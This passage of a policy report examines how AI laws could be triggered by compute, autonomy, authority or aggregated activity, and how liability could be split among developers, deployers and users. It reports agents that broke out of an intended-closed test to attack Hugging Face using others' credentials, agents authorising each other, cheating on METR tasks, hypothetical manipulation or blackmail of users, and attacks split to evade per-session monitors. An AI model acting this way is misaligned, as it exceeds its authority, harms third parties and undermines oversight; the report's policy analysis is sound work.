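Officials with the power to designate individual models can correct either error without changing the threshold for everyone. A proposed California initiative would create an AI Safety Commission that sets its own capability threshold, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The commission could respond to a new training method much faster than the legislature.

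Leicht sees a problem with any rule triggered by a technical condition. If an expert panel decides whether the condition is met, the condition is vague and companies cannot tell whether the rule will cover them. A test makes the condition precise, but developers may be able to manipulate the result. Uncertainty about a panel's decision may lead a cautious developer to shelve a harmless model that the panel would never have designated, a false alarm that appears in no official record.

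Officials may designate too many models, because the public will blame them for a disaster caused by a model they overlooked but will seldom hear about a useful product they delayed. Lobbying by large companies pushes them to designate too few. A duty to publish reasons and a right of appeal would help with unnecessary designations, but not with models that officials have never heard of.

#### Exemptions

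SB 53's revenue threshold protects small companies, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up from the heavier duties if it trains a powerful model before it has sold anything. The California initiative would avoid this gap by using factors such as a company's valuation, capital raised and spending.

Exempting defensive security work would reduce the burden on the clinic's programmer, but the fraudster could claim to be a security tester. The exemption would depend on the user's stated purpose unless somebody checked who the user was and whether the clinic had given permission. Those checks take time, so some honest testers would still have to wait.

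In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) show how drafters might decide which exemptions to keep. They want to limit the computing power that AI companies spend on making models more capable, and they say they prefer false alarms to misses. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything a company does, partly because exempting safety research lets companies use their remaining computing power to make models safer. But if the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development proved too hard to judge, they would consider dropping them and accepting the extra false alarms.

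## Autonomy as a trigger of its own

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends. Someone then connects the model to tools, gives it passwords, and decides how long it may run and when it must ask permission. An autonomy trigger depends on these later decisions, which compute thresholds and tests of the model on its own don't cover.

### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what a system can do, autonomy is what it does without direction or approval, and authority is what somebody has given it access to, such as a mailbox, a bank account or a company's servers. Each can change while the other two stay the same. Suppose a travel agency uses a chat assistant that recommends flights, which an employee then books.

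| What the agency changes | What differs | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| It replaces the model with a more capable one | Capability | Very little, because the employee still makes every booking |
| It keeps the original model and gives it a payment card, but the employee must confirm each purchase | Authority | The employee confirms a bad purchase, or a thief tricks the assistant into revealing the card number |
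| It then drops the confirmation | Autonomy | The assistant buys 200 wrong tickets overnight |

The last two changes add most of the danger, but neither changes the model. A trigger based on the model would therefore cover both the chat assistant and the overnight buyer, or neither.

Companies already separate capability and autonomy when they manage people, since an employee who could do a task alone may still need permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. Its method first rates what an agent can do, which sets an upper limit on the agent's freedom. How much freedom to allow within that limit then depends on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would be accountable. ExxonMobil allows one of its data engineering agents much less freedom than the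 agent's abilities would permit.

Writers on AI agents do not use "autonomy" and "agency" consistently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls access to tools "agency", so an agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has low agency and high autonomy. Other researchers use "agency" to mean a tendency of the model itself.

### Scales that disagree

A statute could set duties by level of autonomy, but it would have to choose a scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) finds that the field has no standard way of classifying or measuring autonomy. It offers its own scale, which runs from a system that performs a single automated task to one that performs every task without oversight.

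The scales can rank the same agents in opposite orders. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts a scale of 0 to 5 from self-driving vehicles. An agent reaches level 3 when it can decide for itself to hand control back to a person. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email, run commands and manage files on their own, but they rated only level 2 because they could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owner. If they learned to do so, they would rise to level 3. *Levels of Autonomy* ranks agents higher the smaller the user's role is, so an agent that starts consulting its user more often moves down. A law that imposed duties from level 3 upwards on Mirsky's scale would therefore exempt agents like those in *Agents of Chaos* until they could reliably recognise when to defer.

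Zheng and colleagues' scale is a better model for a statute because its levels depend on behaviour and decision-making power that reviewers can observe. At the third level, an agent carries out several steps, but either a person must approve its actions or it must be possible to undo them or limit the damage. At the fourth, people set the goal and the limits in advance and do not approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. Heavier duties could reasonably begin at the fourth level. A coding agent that saves changes to a version-control system can stay at the third level because a programmer can restore the old version, but an agent's commands to a chemical plant may be impossible to undo. Under the scale, the company decides from its own questionnaire whether a risk is acceptable, so a legislature would have to set that standard.

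*Levels of Autonomy* also proposes a test. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate is too low, a tester offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds often enough. The amount of help determines its level. This test is more informative than an ordinary capability benchmark, which *Defining AI Agents* reports is still what most evaluations of autonomy rely on. But its ratings, like benchmark scores, can reflect competence rather than independence. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone would need a lot of help to pass, so it would get a low rating even if it were deleting files unsupervised.

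### Measuring and capping agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure a tendency of the model directly. They define agency by three properties that they regard as separate from intelligence:

- preference rigidity, or how consistently a system keeps to its preferences across tasks;
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking for clarification;
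- goal persistence, or how doggedly it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

Their method relies on probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a property from the numbers a model computes internally as it works. Researchers would train the probes on multi-step scenarios for each property. An operator would then set a "slider" for, say, independence to a target between −1 and 1. As the model ran, software would shift its internal state:

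h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer of the model, v is the direction associated with more independence, and α is the size of the push. The software would adjust α until a second probe's reading matched the target. Boddy and Joseph would calibrate the units on a standard set of tests so that a setting meant the same thing across models.

With such a measure, regulators could require tests before release, set lower limits for sensitive uses and ban any agent above a fixed maximum. Insurers could charge more for agents that score high on it. An agent that helps run a power grid might have low independence but high persistence, while a research assistant might have more independence.

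The approach is attractive because a model's internal state would be harder for it to fake than its answers. Goal persistence is also clearly relevant to the July break-in, when many agents continued attacking after they had the answer they needed. But Boddy and Joseph say their design still needs testing. The work they build on adjusted a chatbot's impression of its user's age, gender, education and social status, which is very different from controlling an agent's persistence through days of work. Persistence also makes an agent useful for repairing software, where the first attempt often fails.

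Even a reliable reading of the three properties would not show how much authority an agent has. The travel assistant could score low on all three and still have access to the payment card. A cap on the properties would also be hard to impose on an open-weight model, because anyone running a copy could raise them again.

### The length of task an agent can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures agents by the length of task they can complete, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

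chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the earlier benchmark formula. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's "50% time horizon".

This figure measures the difficulty of a task, so it is a measure of capability. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. People often take the figure to be the time an agent can work alone. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, for example, describes it as how long a system can work before it needs human intervention, but METR rejects that reading on its own page. A deployer can stop an agent with a 12-hour horizon after every step or leave a much weaker one running for a month.

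The length of task an agent can complete still matters for autonomy, because people gain little by leaving an agent alone with work it cannot do. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so if only the leading models reached a legal threshold of 40 hours today, many others would soon reach it too.

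Such a limit would also depend on technical choices that could decide whether a model was covered:

- **Success rate.** In Metavert's table, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of 6.4 hours. At 80% success the order reverses, at 70 and 90 minutes, though the margins of error are wide.
- **Cheating.** METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust.
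- **Human times.** ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 40-hour reading could then be 17 hours or 92.

The same reanalysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The trend is therefore much more robust than any one model's score, so time horizons are useful for deciding when to review a law but poor as a legal threshold. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

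Scores on tidy tasks may also exaggerate how much ordinary work people can hand over. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models, extrapolated from benchmarks, with OpenAI's data on its own work. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) proposes a simpler line, at full autonomy. It argues that people give up more control as a system becomes more autonomous, and that the supposed benefits of agency do not make up for the added risk. Small errors are one source of that risk because they accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. A supervisor who caught and corrected half the errors would raise that to 60%.

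*Levels of Autonomy* is more permissive. It accepts that the risks of a fully autonomous agent may usually outweigh the benefits. But it suggests that such an agent could be justified where the material is so complex that human intervention would make the result worse, or where a closed environment keeps mistakes from reaching the outside world. The July incident weakens the case for the second exception, because OpenAI had intended its test environment to be closed.

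A ban on full autonomy alone would cover harmless systems, such as an unsupervised calculator, and miss dangerous ones, such as an agent that needs one click before it empties a bank account. *Levels of Autonomy* makes a similar point about company safety tests, arguing that an agent that can earn money by itself once a user gives a simple approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval. The case for a ban is stronger for unsupervised agents that can take serious and irreversible actions, but that ban would limit autonomy and authority together.

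### Autonomy in existing law

The state frontier laws mention human oversight mainly when describing the harms they are meant to prevent. Whether a company has duties under these laws depends on compute and revenue. A firm that rents a model and leaves it running unsupervised for a month has no duties under them.

European data protection law comes closer to a true autonomy trigger. Since 2018 it has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore does not necessarily avoid the rule by having a person formally make the final choice. But the rule protects the people a system makes decisions about, so it would not help a company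 whose servers an agent had entered.

### Approval in name only

Suppose an agent proposes 600 payments a day and a clerk must approve each one. An eight-hour day allows 48 seconds per payment. If the clerk spends two seconds on each and never opens an invoice, the agent is in practice acting alone, even though a person has approved every step.

European regulators' guidance on automated decisions requires human review to be more than a token gesture, by a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. An autonomy trigger for agents could add that the reviewer must see what the action will do and have time to consider it. An employer could test whether a clerk is really checking an agent's work by adding some false invoices to the queue and seeing how many the clerk catches, much as airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto baggage scans. Counting refusals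 would not be enough, because a good agent gives its reviewer few reasons to refuse.

An agent that asks for approval less often may be better supervised. The clerk could spend 40 minutes on each payment if only the 12 largest needed review. But someone must decide which actions need review. *Levels of Autonomy* warns that agents may not reliably recognise consequential actions, and that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky ones. A fixed rule, such as review of every payment above $5,000, avoids leaving that choice to the agent, but it misses a fraud made up of small payments.

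### Agents that start other agents

The travel assistant might start five more agents that search for hotels and ask the assistant before booking. *Levels of Autonomy* allows a "user" to be a person or another AI system, so all five could count as supervised even if no human had seen a booking. During the July attack, one agent treated another's "GO" as authorisation.

A statute could prevent this by counting only human approval and by judging the group of agents as a whole. The test would be which bookings, payments and messages reach the outside world without a person's consent. Zheng and colleagues give another reason to judge the whole system: its behaviour may come from the interaction of several agents rather than from any one of them. An employee's consent to the original request should not count as consent to everything that follows, because one click could then authorise the actions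 of a thousand agents.

### A cautious agent with wide access

An AI office assistant may be able to read every email, transfer money and delete records, but ask for approval before changing anything. An autonomy trigger would probably exempt it. Whether the exemption is sensible depends on why the assistant asks. If the bank's software refuses every transfer until an employee enters a code, the limit holds however the model behaves. If the assistant asks because of an instruction in its prompt, the limit depends on the model following that instruction and noticing when it applies, which the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could not reliably do.

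Wide access is dangerous even when the assistant behaves well, because an outsider who takes control of it gains the same access. An assistant that can read confidential mail without asking may also repeat it to the wrong person. These risks are a good reason to make authority a trigger in its own right. A law might require security measures for any agent that can move large sums or destroy records, and relax them where separate software enforces human approval.

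### A setting that changes in a minute

A deployer can switch off an agent's approval requirements for a weekend and restore them before an inspection on Monday. A classification made when the agent went into service may therefore become wrong within days, whereas a model's training compute stays the same.

*Levels of Autonomy* proposes certificates that an outside body would issue after testing an agent. Each would state the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment, and would lapse if any of these changed. A firm that added a tool every week would need about 50 renewals a year, though minor ones could be quick. Applying the rule to how the agent is operating at any given moment would be more practical. Speed limits work even though drivers can change speed in seconds, because the police measure speed at the time. Rules can also rely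 on continuous records, such as those from the devices in EU lorries that record how long drivers have been at the wheel.

Permissions leave similar records. A company can list which accounts an agent may use, what it may spend and who approved each payment, and an inspector can read that list without estimating the model's hidden abilities or anyone's motives. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a federal proposal that would have a government standards agency write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents and tamper-proof logs of their actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, so the bill would make autonomy easier to observe but would not yet make it a trigger.

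These records show the access a deployer granted, but an agent may obtain more. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials. A list of permissions is a good guide to what the travel assistant might do, but such a list is less useful the better an agent is at hacking. Regulators would therefore still need to test the capabilities of the strongest agents.

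## Avoiding a trigger by splitting work or staying below a threshold

Many legal triggers apply to one item at a time, such as a request, a model or a company's training run. But several items together can cause harm even if none of them meets the trigger's condition. People can exploit this by splitting their work into pieces or by stopping just short of a threshold.

### Splitting under each kind of trigger

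An AI company has little evidence of a user's intent except the user's requests. Someone can hide a harmful purpose by splitting a project into requests that each look innocent. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) found that several recent models, though not all, helped more with harmful projects when the requests came in separate sessions. Splitting weakens prevention more than it weakens an intent-based criminal law, because once investigators have identified a person, a prosecutor can examine all the requests together.

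Capability triggers are more vulnerable to splitting, which can keep the condition from ever being met. A safety test normally covers one model, but *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse models together even when each is safe alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar doubt about compute thresholds, asking whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model.

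Regulators cannot simply test every combination of models. Twenty models make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and each new model adds more. Jones and colleagues advised developers to keep testing a model after its release, because combining it with a later model could create new dangers.

### Ways for developers to stay below a threshold

Many models now fall below the compute thresholds because training has become more efficient. A developer can also stay just below a threshold deliberately, and gives up little computing power by doing so. A training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations uses 10% less than one of 10²⁶. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, about three weeks of progress makes up the difference.

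Developers have three other options:

- **Sharing a run.** Two companies each contribute 6 × 10²⁵ operations to one model. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but neither company has used 10²⁶ itself.
- **Copying a larger model.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that this and similar techniques can cut the computing power needed for a given ability by up to about ten times. A developer could keep the large model private and sell only the small one.
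- **Fine-tuning a released model.** One company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. The result has passed the threshold, although each company stayed below it.

All three have ordinary uses. Companies share training runs to save money, and they use distillation to make cheaper models that can run on a phone. To prevent avoidance, a legislature therefore needs either a way to distinguish it from normal engineering or a rule that doesn't depend on the distinction.

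### How US law treats split bank deposits

US banks have long had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer who wants to avoid a report on $27,000 could make three deposits of $9,000. If the bank knows that the deposits are for the same person and they arrive on the same business day, it must add them together and file a report. If the customer spreads them over three days, the daily total never exceeds $10,000, but splitting transactions to avoid the report has been a crime since 1986, known as structuring, even if the money was earned honestly.

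The purpose requirement protects a restaurant that takes in $9,000 a day and deposits it every evening. But it also adds intent to a rule whose appeal was that it depended only on a number. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the customer knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that knowledge requirement the same year.

Under this rule, federal tax investigators seized money from small businesses because their deposits looked like structuring. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found in 2017 that most of the seizures it sampled involved legally earned money. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money from an illegal source or money that someone had split up to conceal another crime.

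The comparison with AI works well for a training run shared between two companies, because sharing the run does not change the finished model, just as splitting $27,000 does not change how much cash the customer has. It works badly for a developer that trains a smaller model to avoid regulation, who is more like a driver slowing down to stay within the speed limit, as the limit is meant to make drivers do. If the smaller model is just as dangerous, the legislature has chosen a poor measure of danger, and punishing the developer's motive will not improve that measure.

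### Adding up computing power

California's SB 53 and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) both count related training toward one total. According to the text reproduced by ETO AGORA, SB 53's total includes computing power that a developer still intends to use, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by announcing a pause at 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU guidelines, which are not legally binding, treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run begins as part of that model's life, and providers are expected to track the total throughout.

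| Situation | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| One company trains a model in stages | Adds the stages together | Add the stages together |
| One company distils its own model | Does not mention distillation | Treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model |
| Several companies share a run | Read literally, looks at each company's own computing power | Usually treat the coordinator or the whole group as the provider |
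| A company fine-tunes someone else's model | Covers the company only if its own computing power exceeds 10²⁶ operations | Presume that the company becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original computing power |

This description of how the EU treats shared runs relies on a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Freshfields. Under SB 53, the model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would be a frontier model but might have no frontier developer. The Act combines the revenue of affiliated companies but has no such provision for their computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking law already has tests for companies under common control, which could cover a developer that splits itself into subsidiaries. Two unrelated companies would need a different rule, such as one that makes everyone who knowingly contributes to a frontier model jointly responsible for it.

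New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The legislature removed that clause when it adopted California's definitions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under California's SB 53, a company that keeps its large model private probably has no duty to publish a report on the smaller distilled version that it sells.

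#### How much fine-tuning to count

Counting all fine-tuning toward a computing threshold would burden many people who pose no danger. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training, and that one website for sharing models listed more than 80,000 altered versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. They propose counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original computing power, whether all at once or in instalments.

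They derive that figure from an estimate of how computing power affects a model's errors in predicting text. If the error measure is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.15, reducing it by 2% requires multiplying the computing power by

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up. They chose 2% because it is about the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably distinguish from chance. It is a reasonable test of whether a model has improved, but it cannot show whether the model has become dangerous, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while barely changing its general ability.

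The EU's allowance of one third is more generous. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the allowance spares most companies that adapt a model. But any allowance creates another threshold that companies can stay below. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original computing power, the total nearly doubles, even though none of them has added a third. The Commission can partly address this by using its power to designate individual models.

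To do these calculations, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model needs to know how much computing power went into the original, which it may not. Freshfields reports that the guidelines then substitute a fixed figure. For models with systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

#### Checking the total

Adding up computing power intrudes little on privacy as long as developers report their own figures, but checking those figures is more intrusive. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one run between several cloud providers. This is concealment rather than a gap in the definition, because the developer has crossed the threshold. The providers will struggle to detect it unless they share information about their customers.

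A law might also require owners to report large groups of chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines how a well-funded developer could avoid such a rule by using many groups, each too small to report. Regulators could lower the reporting threshold, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. A lower threshold would cover universities and ordinary businesses whose chips have nothing to do with frontier AI.

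### Reviewing everything an account does

Reviewing a whole account instead of one conversation is the equivalent, for divided requests, of adding up deposits. Isak and Dressman argue that reviewers should record what a user has obtained from the model, because anyone can give a harmless reason for a request. Their system flags an account once that account has collected enough components of a known kind of attack. In their tests, it found 75.0% of the harmful cases, compared with 44.6% for a system that judged each session separately.

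A trigger based on the components a user has collected across requests is a capability trigger applied to a person, since it depends on what the user can now do. It is a sensible reason for a company to look more closely or refuse the next request, but a poor reason to punish anyone, because a chemistry teacher who writes thrillers could collect the same components innocently.

False alarms are the main harm to honest users. Judging by Isak and Dressman's scores, their system also flagged about 3.6% of the harmless cases, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning harm. At the same rates, the system would flag 750 of the 1,000 and more than 350,000 other people. The company could require more evidence before flagging an account, but it would then miss more of the 1,000.

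*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a system that compares new requests with related earlier ones and sends only rare, suspicious cases for wider review. The system stopped harmful campaigns earlier than one that examined conversations separately, and disrupted fewer harmless conversations. Reviewing more of the record can therefore reduce the burden on honest users, although the paper concludes that such monitoring does not solve the problem.

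Either system requires the company to keep and analyse old conversations, which may include medical questions or business secrets. Accounts also don't always correspond to individual people. If 500 employees share one company account, the review may combine requests from people who have never met. One person can also hold several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) observes that stronger identity checks reduce this mismatch "at a cost in access and privacy". People without official documents might lose access, and a dissident might be afraid to use an AI system under their own name.

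### Sharing warnings between companies

When someone splits a project between several companies' models, no company can see the whole project. Banks have the same problem with customers who use several banks. Since 2001, US law has let banks share information about suspected money laundering, with protection from lawsuits if they follow the rules. Congress could give AI companies similar protection.

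If AI companies shared warnings about users, they would also spread mistaken ones. A security tester wrongly flagged by one company might quickly lose access to every major model and never learn why. Companies could reduce the harm by sharing only a coded account identifier and the type of concern, not conversations, by deleting warnings after a fixed period, and by letting users appeal. Large companies might also use shared warnings to keep out customers who are building rival products, so a law would have to limit the reasons for issuing a warning.

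Even complete cooperation between companies would miss any part of a project that someone did with an open-weight model on their own computer.

### When an agent divides the task itself

An AI agent with a large job often starts several others, gives each a small part and combines the results, because this is faster and keeps each agent's instructions short. In Case 2, the researcher's agent might start twenty others to look for the figures. Together they could break into the website, although none of them has a record of the whole job. The researcher asked only for public figures and may not know that the agent divided the work.

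A ban on splitting work to avoid a trigger does not apply when an agent splits the work and no person intended the avoidance. Pointing to the agent's own purpose would not help a prosecutor if the agent split the work for speed. Banking law's duty to add related items together would still work, because it applies whatever the reason for the split.

The law would still have to define which items are related. Cumulative compute rules are unaffected by how an agent divides its work, but they measure the compute a developer used to train a model, not what twenty copies of it do together. Account review works if all twenty agents run under the researcher's account, but not if some of them use another company's model or, like OpenAI's agents in July, other people's credentials. Shared warnings could help in those cases, but only after at least one company had noticed something suspicious.

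The original task may be a better unit for measuring what agents do. A law could require the software that starts new agents to give each one a label linking it to the request it came from, so that a reviewer could judge the twenty agents' actions together. The label need not identify the researcher, so it would intrude less on privacy than combining everything the researcher has ever asked. It would still burden some honest users, because a large but harmless project can involve thousands of agents and exceed a threshold based on totals. The label would also work only while the agents kept it, so the software that runs them would have to prevent them from changing it.

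## Who answers for an agent: developer, deployer or user

A label that links twenty agents to one request lets an investigator trace a break-in to the researcher who made the request. But the researcher may have done nothing wrong. One company trained the model, and another may have deployed it. A legislature therefore has to decide which of the three must take precautions and which must pay for any harm.

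The choice of trigger often settles who answers for an agent without much discussion. An intent-based trigger points to the user, whose instructions are usually the best evidence of purpose. A trigger based on declared purpose points to whoever offers the system for a particular job, which for a general-purpose model is usually the deployer. A capability trigger points to the developer, who trained the model and can test it.

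Legislators can break these links, as the AI Agent Accountability Act does by covering both operators and developers. They can probably rule out holding the agent itself liable. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which two legal scholars reject both legal personhood for AI systems and the view that these systems are "mere tools", and argue that liability must ultimately fall on people or on legal persons such as companies.

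### Four tests for choosing

Four questions help to choose between the remaining candidates: who can prevent the harm most cheaply, who knows of the risk, who can pay, and whom the victim or the authorities can find.

*The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, made famous the question of who can prevent harm most cheaply. Suppose 10 million people use the agent in Case 2, in which a researcher asks for public figures and the agent breaks into a website. Each user could reduce the risk by reading the agent's log for ten minutes a month. If their time is worth $30 an hour, this would cost $50 million a month in total. If the developer could reduce the risk by the same amount by spending $5 million once on software that stops the agent from using passwords the user has not supplied, the duty should fall on the developer.

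Other precautions are easier for the deployer to take. A hospital whose agent needs only five websites can restrict it to those sites in an afternoon, while the developer doesn't know which sites the hospital needs. The test may therefore assign different precautions to different parties, which is a good reason to divide the duties.

Knowledge of a risk can also spread from developers to deployers. Before July 2026, developers knew far more than their customers about agents that break into computers. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that the Hugging Face incident will change what the law demands of companies that use agents, because such break-ins will seem foreseeable. A deployer that ignores this well-publicised danger in 2027 will therefore have a weaker excuse than one that overlooked it in 2025.

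Ability to pay affects safety as well as compensation. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $200 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million, but the start-up can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $20,000. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would give it more reason to do so, if insurers could price the risk.

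The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill proposed in 2025, includes the last two tests. It would let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and other faults. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer is "available and solvent", according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill would also require foreign providers to register, which would make them easier to find (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*).

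### Where the tests disagree

The table shows how the tests apply to the first three cases. Case 1 appears twice because the fraudster may use a model that a company hosts or an altered open-weight model on his own computer. The entry for Case 2 assumes that a software company sells an agent built on another company's model.

| Test | Case 1: hosted model | Case 1: altered open-weight model | Case 2: researcher | Case 3: internal test |
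|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent it most cheaply? | User, then the host | User; the developer only before release | Developer for general safeguards, deployer for limits on access | Developer |
| Who knows of the risk? | User | User | Developer, and increasingly the deployer | Developer |
| Who can pay? | Host or developer | Developer, if it is large | Developer, or a large deployer | Developer |
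| Whom can the victim find? | Host and developer, sometimes the user | Developer, rarely the user | All three | Developer |

Case 3 is easy because one company trained the model, ran it and gave it the task. The tests give the most conflicting answers in Case 1. The fraudster could have prevented the break-in simply by obeying the law, and he alone knew of his plan, but the clinic may never find him or recover its money. LawAI, a research institute, warned US senators that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI, and that liability law might penalise the wrong actors and leave victims uncompensated. Making the host pay would help the clinic, but it is fair only if the host could reasonably have noticed the attack.

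Responsibility is harder to assign when a fraudster uses an altered open-weight model. The developer is the only party with money and a known address, but it cannot monitor the fraudster's computer or restore the safeguards that were removed. Someone else may have altered the model and published it, which adds a fourth party who is often anonymous.

Case 2 is mainly a choice between the developer and the deployer. Courts have already held deployers responsible for what their systems tell the public. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay in 2024, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries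 in June 2026. Google argued that users could check the summaries, but the court considered the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

Both rulings concern false statements that a company presented as its own. They are less useful for deciding Case 2, where the victim is a website owner who never dealt with the deployer. The Google ruling also gives little guidance on how to divide liability between developer and deployer, because Google both develops the model and runs the search engine.

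### Regulating large developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid choosing by model or by use. Their entity-based rules would cover all of a large developer's activities.

They argue, in part, that model-based triggers require a legislature to define things that keep changing. Developers often restart failed training runs, for example, and the legislature would have to decide whether to count the wasted computation. If a model keeps learning after release, its "training" may never end. A model above the threshold might also design a more efficient successor that falls below it. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

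"New model" is also hard to define, because developers build systems by adjusting and combining older ones. A duty to publish a report on each new model therefore requires a line between a new model and a minor update. Under entity-based regulation, a company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems. It would also report major decisions between those reports, whatever it called them.

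A rule about individual models would miss risks that don't come from any single model. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. A thief might also steal the company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its security.

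Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based triggers because a model can acquire dangerous tendencies during training, before anyone uses it. Users can rarely detect these tendencies and may themselves be the victims. Making users responsible for preventing blackmail, for example, does little good if the agent might blackmail them.

One argument for supervising AI companies compares them to banks. Regulators supervise a bank because a failure inside it can make a safe account risky overnight, whereas they can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks works well for a hosted agent, whose developer can change its instructions or security at any time. It works less well for an open-weight model, because the developer loses control of the model at release, as a drug company does when it ships a drug.

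#### Dangerous agents from small firms

A spending trigger misses small firms that deploy dangerous agents. As training becomes more efficient, a firm could match today's frontier models while spending far less than the $1 billion in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. A deployer would also be exempt if it trained no models but gave someone else's model the passwords to a power station.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulators would still need to watch the leading companies even if dangerous abilities spread widely, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. For everyone else, they admit they "do not have any very good answer". They consider restricting who may possess or use powerful models, but think this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure, partly by using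 frontier models.

Their proposal is therefore strongest as a way to choose who must disclose risks and prepare for them. It is not a theory of who should compensate a victim. On that question, they cite their own separate papers as examples of differing views on whether regulation should replace liability suits or make use of them.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, has a similar focus. It would require "large frontier AI developers" to publish and follow safety plans and submit to audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

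### The user as the agent's principal

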